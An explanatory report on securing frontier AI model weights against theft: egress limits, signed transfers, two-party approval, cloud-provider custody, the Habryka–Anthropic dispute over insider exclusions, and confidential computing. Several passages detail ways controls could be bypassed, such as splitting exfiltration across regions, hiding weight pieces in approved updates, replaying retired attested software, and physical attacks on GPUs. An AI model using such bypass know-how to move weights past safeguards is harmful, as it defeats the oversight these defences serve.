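*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, describes the company's egress limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. To build them, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it counted as an early benefit. Over time it expected to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights "before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise broken in thoroughly. It said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step toward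 this. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit. It designed the whole set of protections against criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, and treated attacks by states that specifically target it as out of scope.

In the same document, Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent security and lists nine controls, including audit logging, logical separation and approval for deploying models. The list, which may not be complete, does not include egress limits. This is an important gap to close for a lab that uses several clouds, because a strict egress limit at the training site does not protect the copy of the weights at a partner's site.

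The minimum time needed to transfer a file under a speed limit is the file's size in bits divided by the limit in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The last column uses RAND's advice that the useful part of a model may be a tenth of its full size.

| Speed | Work that fits it | Time to steal 1 TB | Time to steal 100 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Mbit/s | Logs and test results | 9 days | 22 hours |
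| 100 Mbit/s | A planned release | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | A release in one afternoon | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | Fetching weights in an outage | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 13.3 Gbit/s | A full update every ten minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

If the link is limited to 10 Mbit/s, copying the weights takes days, which gives the lab time to notice a theft if it is monitoring the link. A limit of 13.3 Gbit/s does not protect against theft, because the training run sends the whole model over the link every ten minutes and a thief could copy it just as quickly. Any limit low enough to stop the thief would also stop the training run.

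Serving has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the 50 replicas in one region together write a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each. The text alone needs 32 Mbit/s, and a thief copying weights at that rate could take the full terabyte in three days. The lab could reduce the risk by sending all answers through a separate gateway that accepts only text and counts how much each user receives.

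Limits at different sites also add up. If each of 20 regions has its own 10 Mbit/s limit, an intruder who has got into all of them through the lab's build system can copy a twentieth of the file from each. The combined speed is 200 Mbit/s, which cuts the time to copy the whole file from nine days to 11 hours. Each region's traffic looks modest, so the lab needs to add up the traffic from all its providers in one place.

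### Sending only the changes

The most promising way to make the link slower is to send less data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding makes this possible. The trainer keeps a precise version of each weight, while the generating machines use a 16-bit version. In the common BF16 format, a weight near 0.01 can only change in steps of about 0.00006. If a training step shifts the precise weight by 0.000001, the rounded weight usually stays the same. Reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments, so most of the rounded weights don't change in a given step and the trainer doesn't have to send them.

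Machines that receive only the changes end up with the same numbers as if they had downloaded the full file. *SparseRL-Sync* reduced traffic about a hundredfold. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) sends the changes directly within a cluster and can use shared storage between clusters. Cursor's updates for Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, came to "a handful of gigabytes".

If each update is 5 GB, sending one every ten minutes needs only 67 Mbit/s, and a thief who took over the entire link would need 33 hours to move 1 TB. In general, if an update is one two-hundredth of the file, stealing the file takes 200 update periods. A thief who took the whole link would also stop the updates, which the lab would notice quickly. One who used a tenth of it to stay hidden would need two weeks, or about 33 hours for the useful 100 GB. This gives the lab much longer than ten minutes to notice the theft,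 although more frequent updates would shorten that time.

The changes to the weights can't run as a model by themselves, but they still need protection because a thief who already has an earlier full version could use them to keep the stolen copy up to date. The remote cluster also needs a complete set of weights to start from, and a machine that loses its copy needs another. A lab could deliver the first set by courier or over a slow, closely supervised link, and size the permanent link for the changes alone. The remote cluster still holds a full copy while it works, so limits on data leaving it matter as much as those at the training site.

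### Controlling where transfers go and who starts them

When the link has to be fast, the lab must rely on controlling how the link is used. It can restrict traffic to individually approved buckets or machines.

The lab can also require a separate system to sign each transfer job. A job might specify the file's hash, the destination, the maximum size and an expiry time. A transfer service sends the data only if the signature is valid. If that service is the only program with a route out, an intruder on a training machine could read the weights but not send them anywhere.

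A person can approve the rarer jobs. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account can't get this permission alone.

Requiring two people to approve each transfer adds a few minutes' work to a release to three new providers. But a training run that sends an update every ten minutes sends 144 a day, and the two people would soon approve them without looking. They could instead approve the whole run once, with a single destination, a fixed end date, and limits of 5 GB per update and one update every ten minutes. Software would then sign each update that met those conditions. The lab would have to protect the signing software and its key about as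 carefully as the weights, and an intruder who controlled the training system could still hide pieces of the weights in updates of the approved size.

### One building per enclave

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 would avoid most of these problems by forbidding the fast link. The task force is a nonprofit that wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to withstand attacks from the most capable states. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

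The draft confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise the limit. Larger transfers go on encrypted physical media. Operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

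Thiergart and colleagues let each lab set the cap according to the size of its models. They recognize that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they suggest ways to keep the output small, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. Traffic between sites on the lab's wider secure network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

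This is strict but workable for releases, because a lab with enclaves at three providers could send each a drive, and a day's delay would rarely matter. Each provider would have to offer a building that met the draft's physical requirements, which draw on US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

Training across several sites may be infeasible, according to the draft. Its one suggestion, labeled speculative, is reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Gradients are the computed adjustments to the weights, and a trillion of them at four bytes each take up 4 TB. That fits easily on a drive, but between deliveries each site would train without the others' latest results.

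Sending only the changes to the weights might fit under the cap if updates were less frequent. At 10 Mbit/s, a 5 GB update takes 67 minutes, so a cluster could get new weights about once an hour instead of every ten minutes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the training method tolerates attempts generated by a slightly outdated model.

Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence on this and, if no connection can be secured, for ways to train across sites using physical media.

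## What the owner of the machines can reach

Access policies, logs and egress limits mostly run on the cloud provider's equipment. These controls restrict the lab's staff and outside intruders, who cannot change that equipment, but the provider's staff may be able to bypass them because the provider can. How much access they can gain depends on who has custody of the weights.

Custody is practical control over the machines and accounts where the weights are. It differs from ownership, which lets the lab sue a thief but doesn't keep the thief out, and from authorized access, which is permission to read or use the weights. A researcher approved to load a model from a laptop has authorized access but no custody of the server. A technician who replaces parts in that server can open the case despite having no permission to read anything on it.

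The lab and the provider often share custody. The lab may control the cloud account while the provider controls the building, the server and the network.

### Three custody arrangements

A lab can rent machines and run its own cloud organization on them, let the cloud company offer the model as a service, or rent from a company that builds competing models. These arrangements overlap. For example, Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud and develops Gemini.

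When the lab runs its own cloud organization, it writes the access policies, creates the workload identities and keeps the logs. The provider's employees are not users in that organization, so the lab's policies do little to restrict them. The provider has to keep them away from customers' data through internal permissions, staff supervision and server design. The lab can ask for auditors' reports on these measures, but it can't test them with a dummy file, as it can its own policies.

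Businesses that use a lab's model through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry send their requests to the cloud company rather than to the lab. The cloud company checks the login, returns the model's answer and sends the bill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure as well as directly from Anthropic. The list does not show whose accounts hold the weights or who operates the servers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has declined to discuss specific partnerships.

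A service of this kind could work in at least three ways, and they give the provider very different amounts of custody:

| Where the weights are | Whose access policies apply | What the lab may be unable to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In an account that the provider owns | The provider's | Who reads the file, unless the provider shares its logs |
| In the lab's account, which the provider's service can read | The lab's, until the service reads the file | What happens to the weights after that |
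| On machines the lab runs elsewhere, with the provider passing on requests | The lab's | Nothing extra because of the service |

The first version leaves the lab with the least control. An AWS guardrail policy that Anthropic wrote would not apply to a file in Amazon's own account. Amazon would decide which of its programs and employees could read the file and whether to log the reads. Anthropic would have to negotiate protections in the contract, including a right to see the logs and a requirement that Amazon delete the weights when the contract ended. It would also depend on Amazon to report how many copies existed.

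In the second version, the lab can let only one identity read the weights and can keep its own log of those reads, but that identity belongs to the provider's service. The log would look normal even if someone at the provider then copied the weights from the serving machines. In the third version, the provider never holds the weights, although whoever rents machines to the lab still has some custody of the weights.

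The customer's data has to stay private too. A business may buy through its existing cloud provider so that fewer companies see its prompts. If the contract bars the lab from seeing them, the lab loses a way to detect misuse. Anthropic accepts a similar limit for Claude Gov, its models for national security work, which run in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic reported in February that it did not monitor how they used the models.

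A rival that rents machines to the lab may have the same physical access as any other provider, but it has more reason to use it. A GPU cloud that builds no models of its own would have to find a buyer for stolen weights. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have chips that could run the weights and researchers who could study them. They could also benefit without running the stolen model, by learning how the lab designed it. This kind of copying would be hard to prove, because a design idea in a rival's next model could have come from somewhere else.

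### The charge that Anthropic broke its own policy

The most detailed public argument about custody of model weights took place in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Habryka started from the claim that a lab's weights are no more secure than its compute providers.

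Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, required the company to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard for models above certain levels of capability. One such level was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

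Habryka's argument has four premises:

1. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which includes any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in ordinary data centers that these companies run.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give its espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

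If all four are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group that its policy covered. Habryka cared about whether the policy meant anything. He did not call the lack of protection reckless, and he wrote that he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world.

Anthropic listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers its standard covered, and made no exception for its suppliers. It excluded about ten non-state groups that had the resources or backing of a state and could develop new attacks using zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Habryka gave two reasons why the cloud companies were not among the excluded groups. First, a provider could steal the weights without a state's help or any new kind of attack. This is not very convincing, because Anthropic defined the excluded groups by their capabilities, not by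 what a particular theft required, and Google employs a well-known team that finds zero-days. His second reason is better: if Amazon and Google counted, so would many other organizations, and the number of excluded groups could not stay near ten.

Habryka inferred which data centers held Claude's weights from where customers could use Claude, which was in many AWS and Google Cloud regions and, by the time of the post, on Microsoft Foundry. The inference is reasonable for Amazon and Google, since Anthropic has confirmed that it serves Claude on both companies' chips. But availability in a region doesn't show that the region has a copy of the weights, because a service can accept a request in one region and answer it from another. The inference is weakest for Microsoft, which could have been selling access to a model that ran elsewhere. Anthropic's minimum spending on Microsoft's cloud began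 only in November 2026, a year after the post.

Habryka also doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or entry logs that nobody could tamper with. Even if it did, he argued, the provider could mislead Anthropic about where its servers were and what the cameras covered.

**Physical access.** According to Habryka, an espionage team with an executive's support could alter a data center's entry logs. It could also redirect a new server's setup to a machine of its choice, and Anthropic's software might then load the weights onto that machine as usual. The team would need to succeed in only one data center.

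A commenter on the post replied that standing next to a server does not give someone access to its data. The commenter wrote that AWS designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged employees cannot reach customer data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The commenter believed that any competent cloud company had similar controls.

This is a good answer to the threat of a rogue technician but a less convincing one to the attack Habryka described, in which the company itself wants the weights. AWS designs Nitro and controls its software, so an executive who could direct the right engineers might be able to have them weaken the barrier that stops everyone else. Many people would have to take part in the crime or fail to notice it, and anyone who noticed could report it.

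Habryka's main evidence that cloud providers could extract the weights was a paper by Anthropic on what data centers would need in order to keep a model secret from the people who run them. He wrote that most of those measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers had not fully implemented them. He guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to a typical server rack could read the weights unencrypted.

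Another commenter objected that Habryka had not identified a specific control that would fail. Data centers have guards and staff checks as well as technical protections, and some of these companies also run clouds for US government secrets. Habryka offered to bet at 2:1 odds that an independent expert would agree with him. He conceded that Anthropic might have negotiated better protection than ordinary customers get, though he thought it unlikely. Neither side could settle the matter without knowing the terms of Anthropic's contracts.

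### Anthropic's two replies

Clinton replied that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, and had made no exceptions for cloud partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even if their executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that an amendment on 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record.

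Clinton's first reply doesn't refute Habryka's argument. Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere, and a provider could still steal the weights if the standard was never meant to prevent that.

A company can also be wrong about where its protections apply. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people working through outside vendors had this unfiltered access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. This was a failure of filters, not of weight security, but it was happening when Clinton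 gave his assurance, and it involved outside companies.

In the second reply, Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, wrote that the amendment had put Habryka's threat out of scope. Previously, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. Anthropic argued in the policy's changelog that models at this level did not warrant protection against either group.

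Karnofsky also explained that he was not very worried because, at that level of capability, he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. The standard therefore had to stop opportunistic thieves. He did not think theft by a cloud company would add much to the danger from such terrorists, though it could with more capable models. Habryka found this reasonable but objected that a reader could not have learned it from the policy.

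### Who counts as an insider

The amendment resolves Habryka's objection only if a provider's employees and executives count as "insiders". He took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors, and everyone he had asked read it the same way. Karnofsky thought the word could cover anyone with authorized access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

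The wording of the policy favors Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers. It covered partners in a separate requirement to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Much of that requirement would have little purpose if everyone at a partner with access to the machines were an exempt insider. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and many people at a cloud company have that access.

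The two readings exclude very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that the broad one covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in this category.

That reply introduced a third reading of "sophisticated insiders." Karnofsky explained that he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead.

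| Who the policy excludes | A provider's technician with access to the servers | A provider's executive who orders a theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems (Habryka) | Still covered | Still covered |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including partners' staff | Excluded | Excluded if the executive can get access |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Still covered | Still covered, unless authorized |

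Karnofsky's clarification therefore brought most of the attackers Habryka described back into scope, and Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against people at its partners who had physical access but no authorization, though he said that he did not know all the details and that the judgment was not his to make. He guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but was not confident. By the end, the two men disagreed mainly about whether somebody who controls the machines can extract the weights.

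Habryka estimated a 75% chance that a neutral third party would agree with his reading of the policy. Under the policy, however, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would decide how to read any unintentionally ambiguous wording, and Anthropic would aim to clarify it in the next update. Habryka has the better reading of the text, but the charge of a breach remains unproven because it also depends on facts about physical access that neither side has made public.

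A broad exclusion would also weaken protection against attackers who are clearly in scope. Another commenter pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. The commenter doubted that Anthropic's standard could stop a criminal who had taken over a privileged engineer's account if it did not have to withstand misuse of that engineer's access. The same applies to a provider's engineers.

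### How likely a provider is to try

Habryka's personal guess, not a calculation, was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of such a theft. He also guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights in a similar way within the next year. The 6% includes attempts that fail and attempts against labs other than Anthropic.

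Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such theft unless AI became far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, said there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. He wrote that a theft would be a felony and could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company.

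Habryka replied with an example of when a theft might pay. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 30% × 10%, or 3% of the company's value. The expected loss is 10% of whatever Microsoft would lose if it were caught. Shareholders therefore gain in expectation only if getting caught would cost the company less than 30% of its value.

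A 10% chance of getting caught seems too low for a plan that needs several people to keep quiet. At 30%, the theft would be profitable only if exposure cost less than a tenth of the company's value. The calculation also leaves out the prison time that executives, unlike shareholders, would face. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit felonies under pressure. He cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, from which he thought the company had much less to gain.

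These odds have little bearing on whether Anthropic broke its policy. It had promised protection against a class of attackers, without limiting the promise to those with a good reason to attack. The odds matter more to a lab deciding how much to spend on defenses against its providers. Even a small chance of theft may justify a large expense, because the lab can't take the weights back once they are stolen.

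In a postscript, Habryka suggested that the Microsoft deal had made matters much worse, because he understood Microsoft's data centers to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, attackers might get in even without help from executives. He said he was "really not confident" of this and cited only Microsoft's general reputation as evidence.

### What Anthropic states now

Habryka had suggested an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word from "insider", or at least a clear definition. Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but in its risk report that month it defined sophisticated insiders in almost the same words as before, without specifying whether they could include a provider's employees.

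The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. Anthropic explained in the report that its earlier lists of required controls were "overly rigid". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

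The policy mentions partners mainly in its oversight rules. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, as under the old version. Anthropic must also describe its security measures in regular risk reports. It may redact details about the organizations it works with, for example to honor its contracts with them, so a provider's contract could keep the public from learning how well that provider protects the weights.

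One of the industry recommendations bears directly on renting from rivals. Under it, developers of AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams should be able to withstand the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. Companies within that regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". By implication, a lab whose cloud provider builds competing models outside any such regime should treat the provider as a possible thief. Developers should also protect against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including their own chief executive. This is much stricter than the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

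According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, again listed corporate espionage among the threats its protections cover and again excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic acknowledged that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop those attackers. It expected the problem to grow as it added computing capacity at providers of "uneven security maturity", though it does not seem to have ranked those providers publicly. Better defenses against distillation would also increase the risk of theft, because a rival that could no longer imitate a model cheaply would have more reason to steal it.

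Losing a model's weights has also become more dangerous since Karnofsky gave his view. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 invitation-only because of its hacking ability, then released Fable 5, which has the same weights but stronger filters. Anyone who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5.

Both risk reports list the same ten security controls, including the egress limits and two-party approvals that Anthropic described in 2025 and rules that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. In the August report, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. The controls mostly restrict Anthropic's own employees, devices, cloud accounts and networks. Anthropic includes physical attacks in its threat modeling, but none of the ten controls would by itself stop someone who could open a server and read its memory.

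## Hiding weights from the machine's owner with confidential computing

Once a program has decrypted the weights, anyone with full control of the server can ordinarily read them. Confidential computing is hardware protection for data in use. The processor closes part of its memory to everything else on the machine, including the provider's hypervisor, and can prove to an outsider which software is running inside. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or an enclave. (The SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves are something different.)

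*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a reference design that a lab could use to serve a model this way on rented machines. It is probably the paper Habryka cited as evidence that cloud providers could extract Claude's weights. It does not cover training or whether Anthropic protects its own weights this way.

### From encrypted file to running model

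In the reference design, the weights become readable only at the end of a sequence of checks:

1. The lab encrypts the weights before uploading them. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, a system that releases keys only under rules the lab has set.
2. When a rented machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of each layer of software it loads, from the first startup code to the program that will run the model.
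3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the public key. This signed report is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list that the lab has approved.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program has the private key, so an eavesdropper can't use the reply.
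6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory. If the accelerator supports confidential computing, the program re-encrypts them for the trip to the chip. Some accelerators also encrypt their traffic with each other.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If an intruder in the lab's build system adds code that sends the weights out, and the lab approves the resulting program, the key service will release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting both the lab and the provider read the source code. Each can then build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

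The lab also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder can start a retired version with a known flaw, wait for it to receive the key, and then use the flaw to take the weights.

### Where to keep the key

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the host provider's own key service, which may already be able to verify that provider's attestation reports. But then the provider has both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them, and so does anyone who takes over the lab's administrator account there. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an intruder with the lab's AWS administrator account edits the key's policy and decrypts the weights without accessing the enclave. A guardrail policy could stop that intruder, but it wouldn't protect the weights from AWS, which enforces the policy.

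A lab can instead run a key service on its own machine, possibly at another provider. Then a company that hosted only the encrypted weights or only the key service could not decrypt the weights by itself. The lab has to build this service securely, connect it to the serving machines over an outside network, and check every provider's attestation reports carefully, because a mistake in the check could release the key to a fake enclave.

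The strictest arrangement puts the key service inside an enclave too, so the key never exists outside protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Doing so is difficult because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose their keys when they restart.

For a particularly dangerous model, the lab can also keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit an internal model with a few long-running replicas better than a public one whose replicas start and stop all day.

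### What it stops and what it leaves out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers models that a lab sends to machines run by someone else. The design should stop an administrator of the host from reading the program's memory, attaching debugging tools to it or taking unencrypted weights off the disk. The same limits apply to an intruder who has taken over the host. The owner can still switch the machine off, but can't read the weights through normal control of it.

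NVIDIA does not promise protection against flaws in the program that runs the model, a compromised administrator of the key service, physical attacks, or side channels. Side channels are signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal information about a computation.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a more detailed paper from the company, excludes fewer physical attacks. It lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope, such as attaching a device to the connection between processor and GPU to record the traffic. It excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks", which it does not define. These might include analysis of a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals, and invasive probing of the chip. The model developer Cohere lists these as remaining risks in its *Security Model* for a serving product built on confidential computing.

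These attacks take equipment, skill and time with the machine. The company that owns the data center could have all three, while a thief who breaks in for an hour may have none. The protection is therefore weakest against an owner who deliberately attacks the machine, which was the case Habryka raised.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's design controls who may read a GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents. The chip reads the weights constantly, and the paper argues that decrypting them each time would be too slow. Anyone who bypassed the chip's access checks and read the memory would therefore find the weights unencrypted.

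### NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA's current design joins the GPU to a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU and its driver set up a shared key at startup and encrypt everything they send each other. The data passes through shared memory, where others on the host can read it only in encrypted form. The GPU also disables a hardware debugging port and its performance counters, and blocks the server's remote management chip from reaching customer data.

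NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with one from the Intel or AMD processor. The proof therefore comes from the chip makers rather than the company renting out the machine, which matters most when that company is a rival such as SpaceX.

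The lab still has to trust NVIDIA, and outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied it in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). They could experiment with the GPU's kernel module, the only open-source component, but had to make informed guesses about some of the rest. They found security problems and reported them to NVIDIA.

Large models need several GPUs. Eight Hopper GPUs can work together in a protected mode, but the NVLink connections between them carry unencrypted data. Blackwell encrypts those connections for up to eight GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Eight chips are enough for the 1 TB model in the earlier example. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026 according to VentureBeat, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs. Jain and colleagues point out that the protection still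 does not cover the network between racks, which a large training run needs.

The machines a lab can rent are more limited. Google Cloud offers confidential machines with H100 GPUs, from the Hopper generation. According to its *Release notes*, a confidential machine with a single RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, became generally available in August 2026. One such GPU has far too little memory for a trillion-parameter model, and Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* says that confidential GPU machines can't be clustered to share a workload. A large customer may be able to get more than the standard offer. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a system that Google built with Apple to run Apple's private AI service on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud.

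Pattern Labs and Anthropic name AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as providers with confidential computing products, but do not discuss Oracle or CoreWeave. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on protected virtual machines, and CoreWeave rents out whole servers without a hypervisor, so the lab or CoreWeave would have to add one.

Confidential computing now slows a model only slightly. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on cut throughput by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many the server handled at once. NVIDIA advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance, but the worst result was 92.5%. Jain and colleagues cite older tests that found a slowdown of 10 to 20%. If throughput fell by 5%, a lab that needed 1,000 replicas of a model would need about 53 more to handle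 the same load.

### Google TPUs

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini on TPUs to process private data from users' devices without letting Google's staff read the data. The service's ordinary processors use AMD's confidential computing. The TPU servers use what Google calls a hardened platform, available since its sixth-generation TPU, with properties "comparable to" an enclave's. Nobody can log in to these servers to run commands, and Google says it has hardened them against physical theft of data. The servers check each other's attestation and encrypt the traffic between them, so the design covers many connected machines.

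Google provides every step of the proof. Its Titan security chip anchors the attestation, an internal service compares the attestation with internal reference values, and an internal key store supplies the secret. Google has published hashes of the programs, and an outside auditor has reviewed the design. At launch, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to allow this.

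Private AI Compute protects users' data on machines where Google runs its own model. Google's paper does not say whether a customer that rents TPUs, such as Anthropic, can use the same protections for its weights. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a chip called TPU 8tx for customers who want confidential inference, including on "frontier or proprietary models", and marks it "coming soon".

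### AWS Trainium and Nitro

AWS runs its servers on the Nitro System, a combination of special hardware and a small hypervisor. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS's service terms guarantee that its own operators can't access customers' machines. A customer can set aside part of a virtual machine as a Nitro Enclave. The hypervisor supplies the enclave's attestation report, so the signature on the report comes from AWS's own system.

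The paper gives NVIDIA's H100 as its example of an accelerator with built-in confidential computing and does not discuss Trainium. If a chip lacks this support, the lab can attach it to an enclave on the main processor or treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave. The paper calls this "not airtight", because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted. The second option also puts the operating system inside the protected area, which gives an intruder more software to attack.

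Before relying on Trainium, a lab would need AWS to say whether the chip encrypts its traffic, whether the attestation report covers the chip's own software, and whether the protection extends to many connected chips. Anthropic, which relies heavily on Trainium, may have these answers under private contracts.

| Accelerator | What the design protects | Who signs the proof | Many connected chips | Availability |
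| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper | GPU memory, through access control; traffic to the main processor | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD | Up to 8, with unencrypted links between them | Google Cloud, without clusters |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | The same, plus traffic between GPUs | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD | Up to 8, with encrypted links | A one-GPU machine at Google Cloud |
| Google TPU | User data in Google's own AI service | Google | Encrypted traffic between servers | TPU 8tx "coming soon" for customers |
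| AWS Trainium with Nitro | The virtual machine, from AWS's operators; the chip's own protection is unclear | AWS | Unclear | AWS |

### One rule for three kinds of proof

A lab might want to apply one rule across all its clouds, releasing the weights key only to an approved program on genuine, protected hardware. On NVIDIA machines, the key service can check reports from the GPU and the main processor. It can also require encrypted links between the GPUs and refuse a GPU in developer mode, which turns the performance counters back on. At AWS, it can check a report from AWS's own hypervisor. With TPUs, it would have to rely on Google's statement that the check had succeeded, if customers got the same arrangement that Private AI Compute had at launch.

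If the rule accepts any of the three proofs, the least demanding one determines how well the weights are protected. A thief who can't forge NVIDIA's proof can try to forge another. A provider that signs its own proof could, in principle, approve a machine that isn't protected. Giving each provider's copy a different key helps the lab cut off one provider and see which copy a machine has opened, but each key still decrypts a copy of the same model.

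A common format doesn't remove the difference either. Google Cloud issues attestation results as OpenID Connect tokens, which workloads also use for federated logins. A program in one of Google's enclaves can present its token to AWS and receive a key stored there. AWS can check that the token is genuine, but normally relies on Google's judgment that the machine was protected. Customers of Google's Confidential Space, a product for working on data that several parties want to keep from each other, can now have Intel verify the machine instead. The verifier is then a different company from the machine's owner, at least for hardware that Intel can verify.

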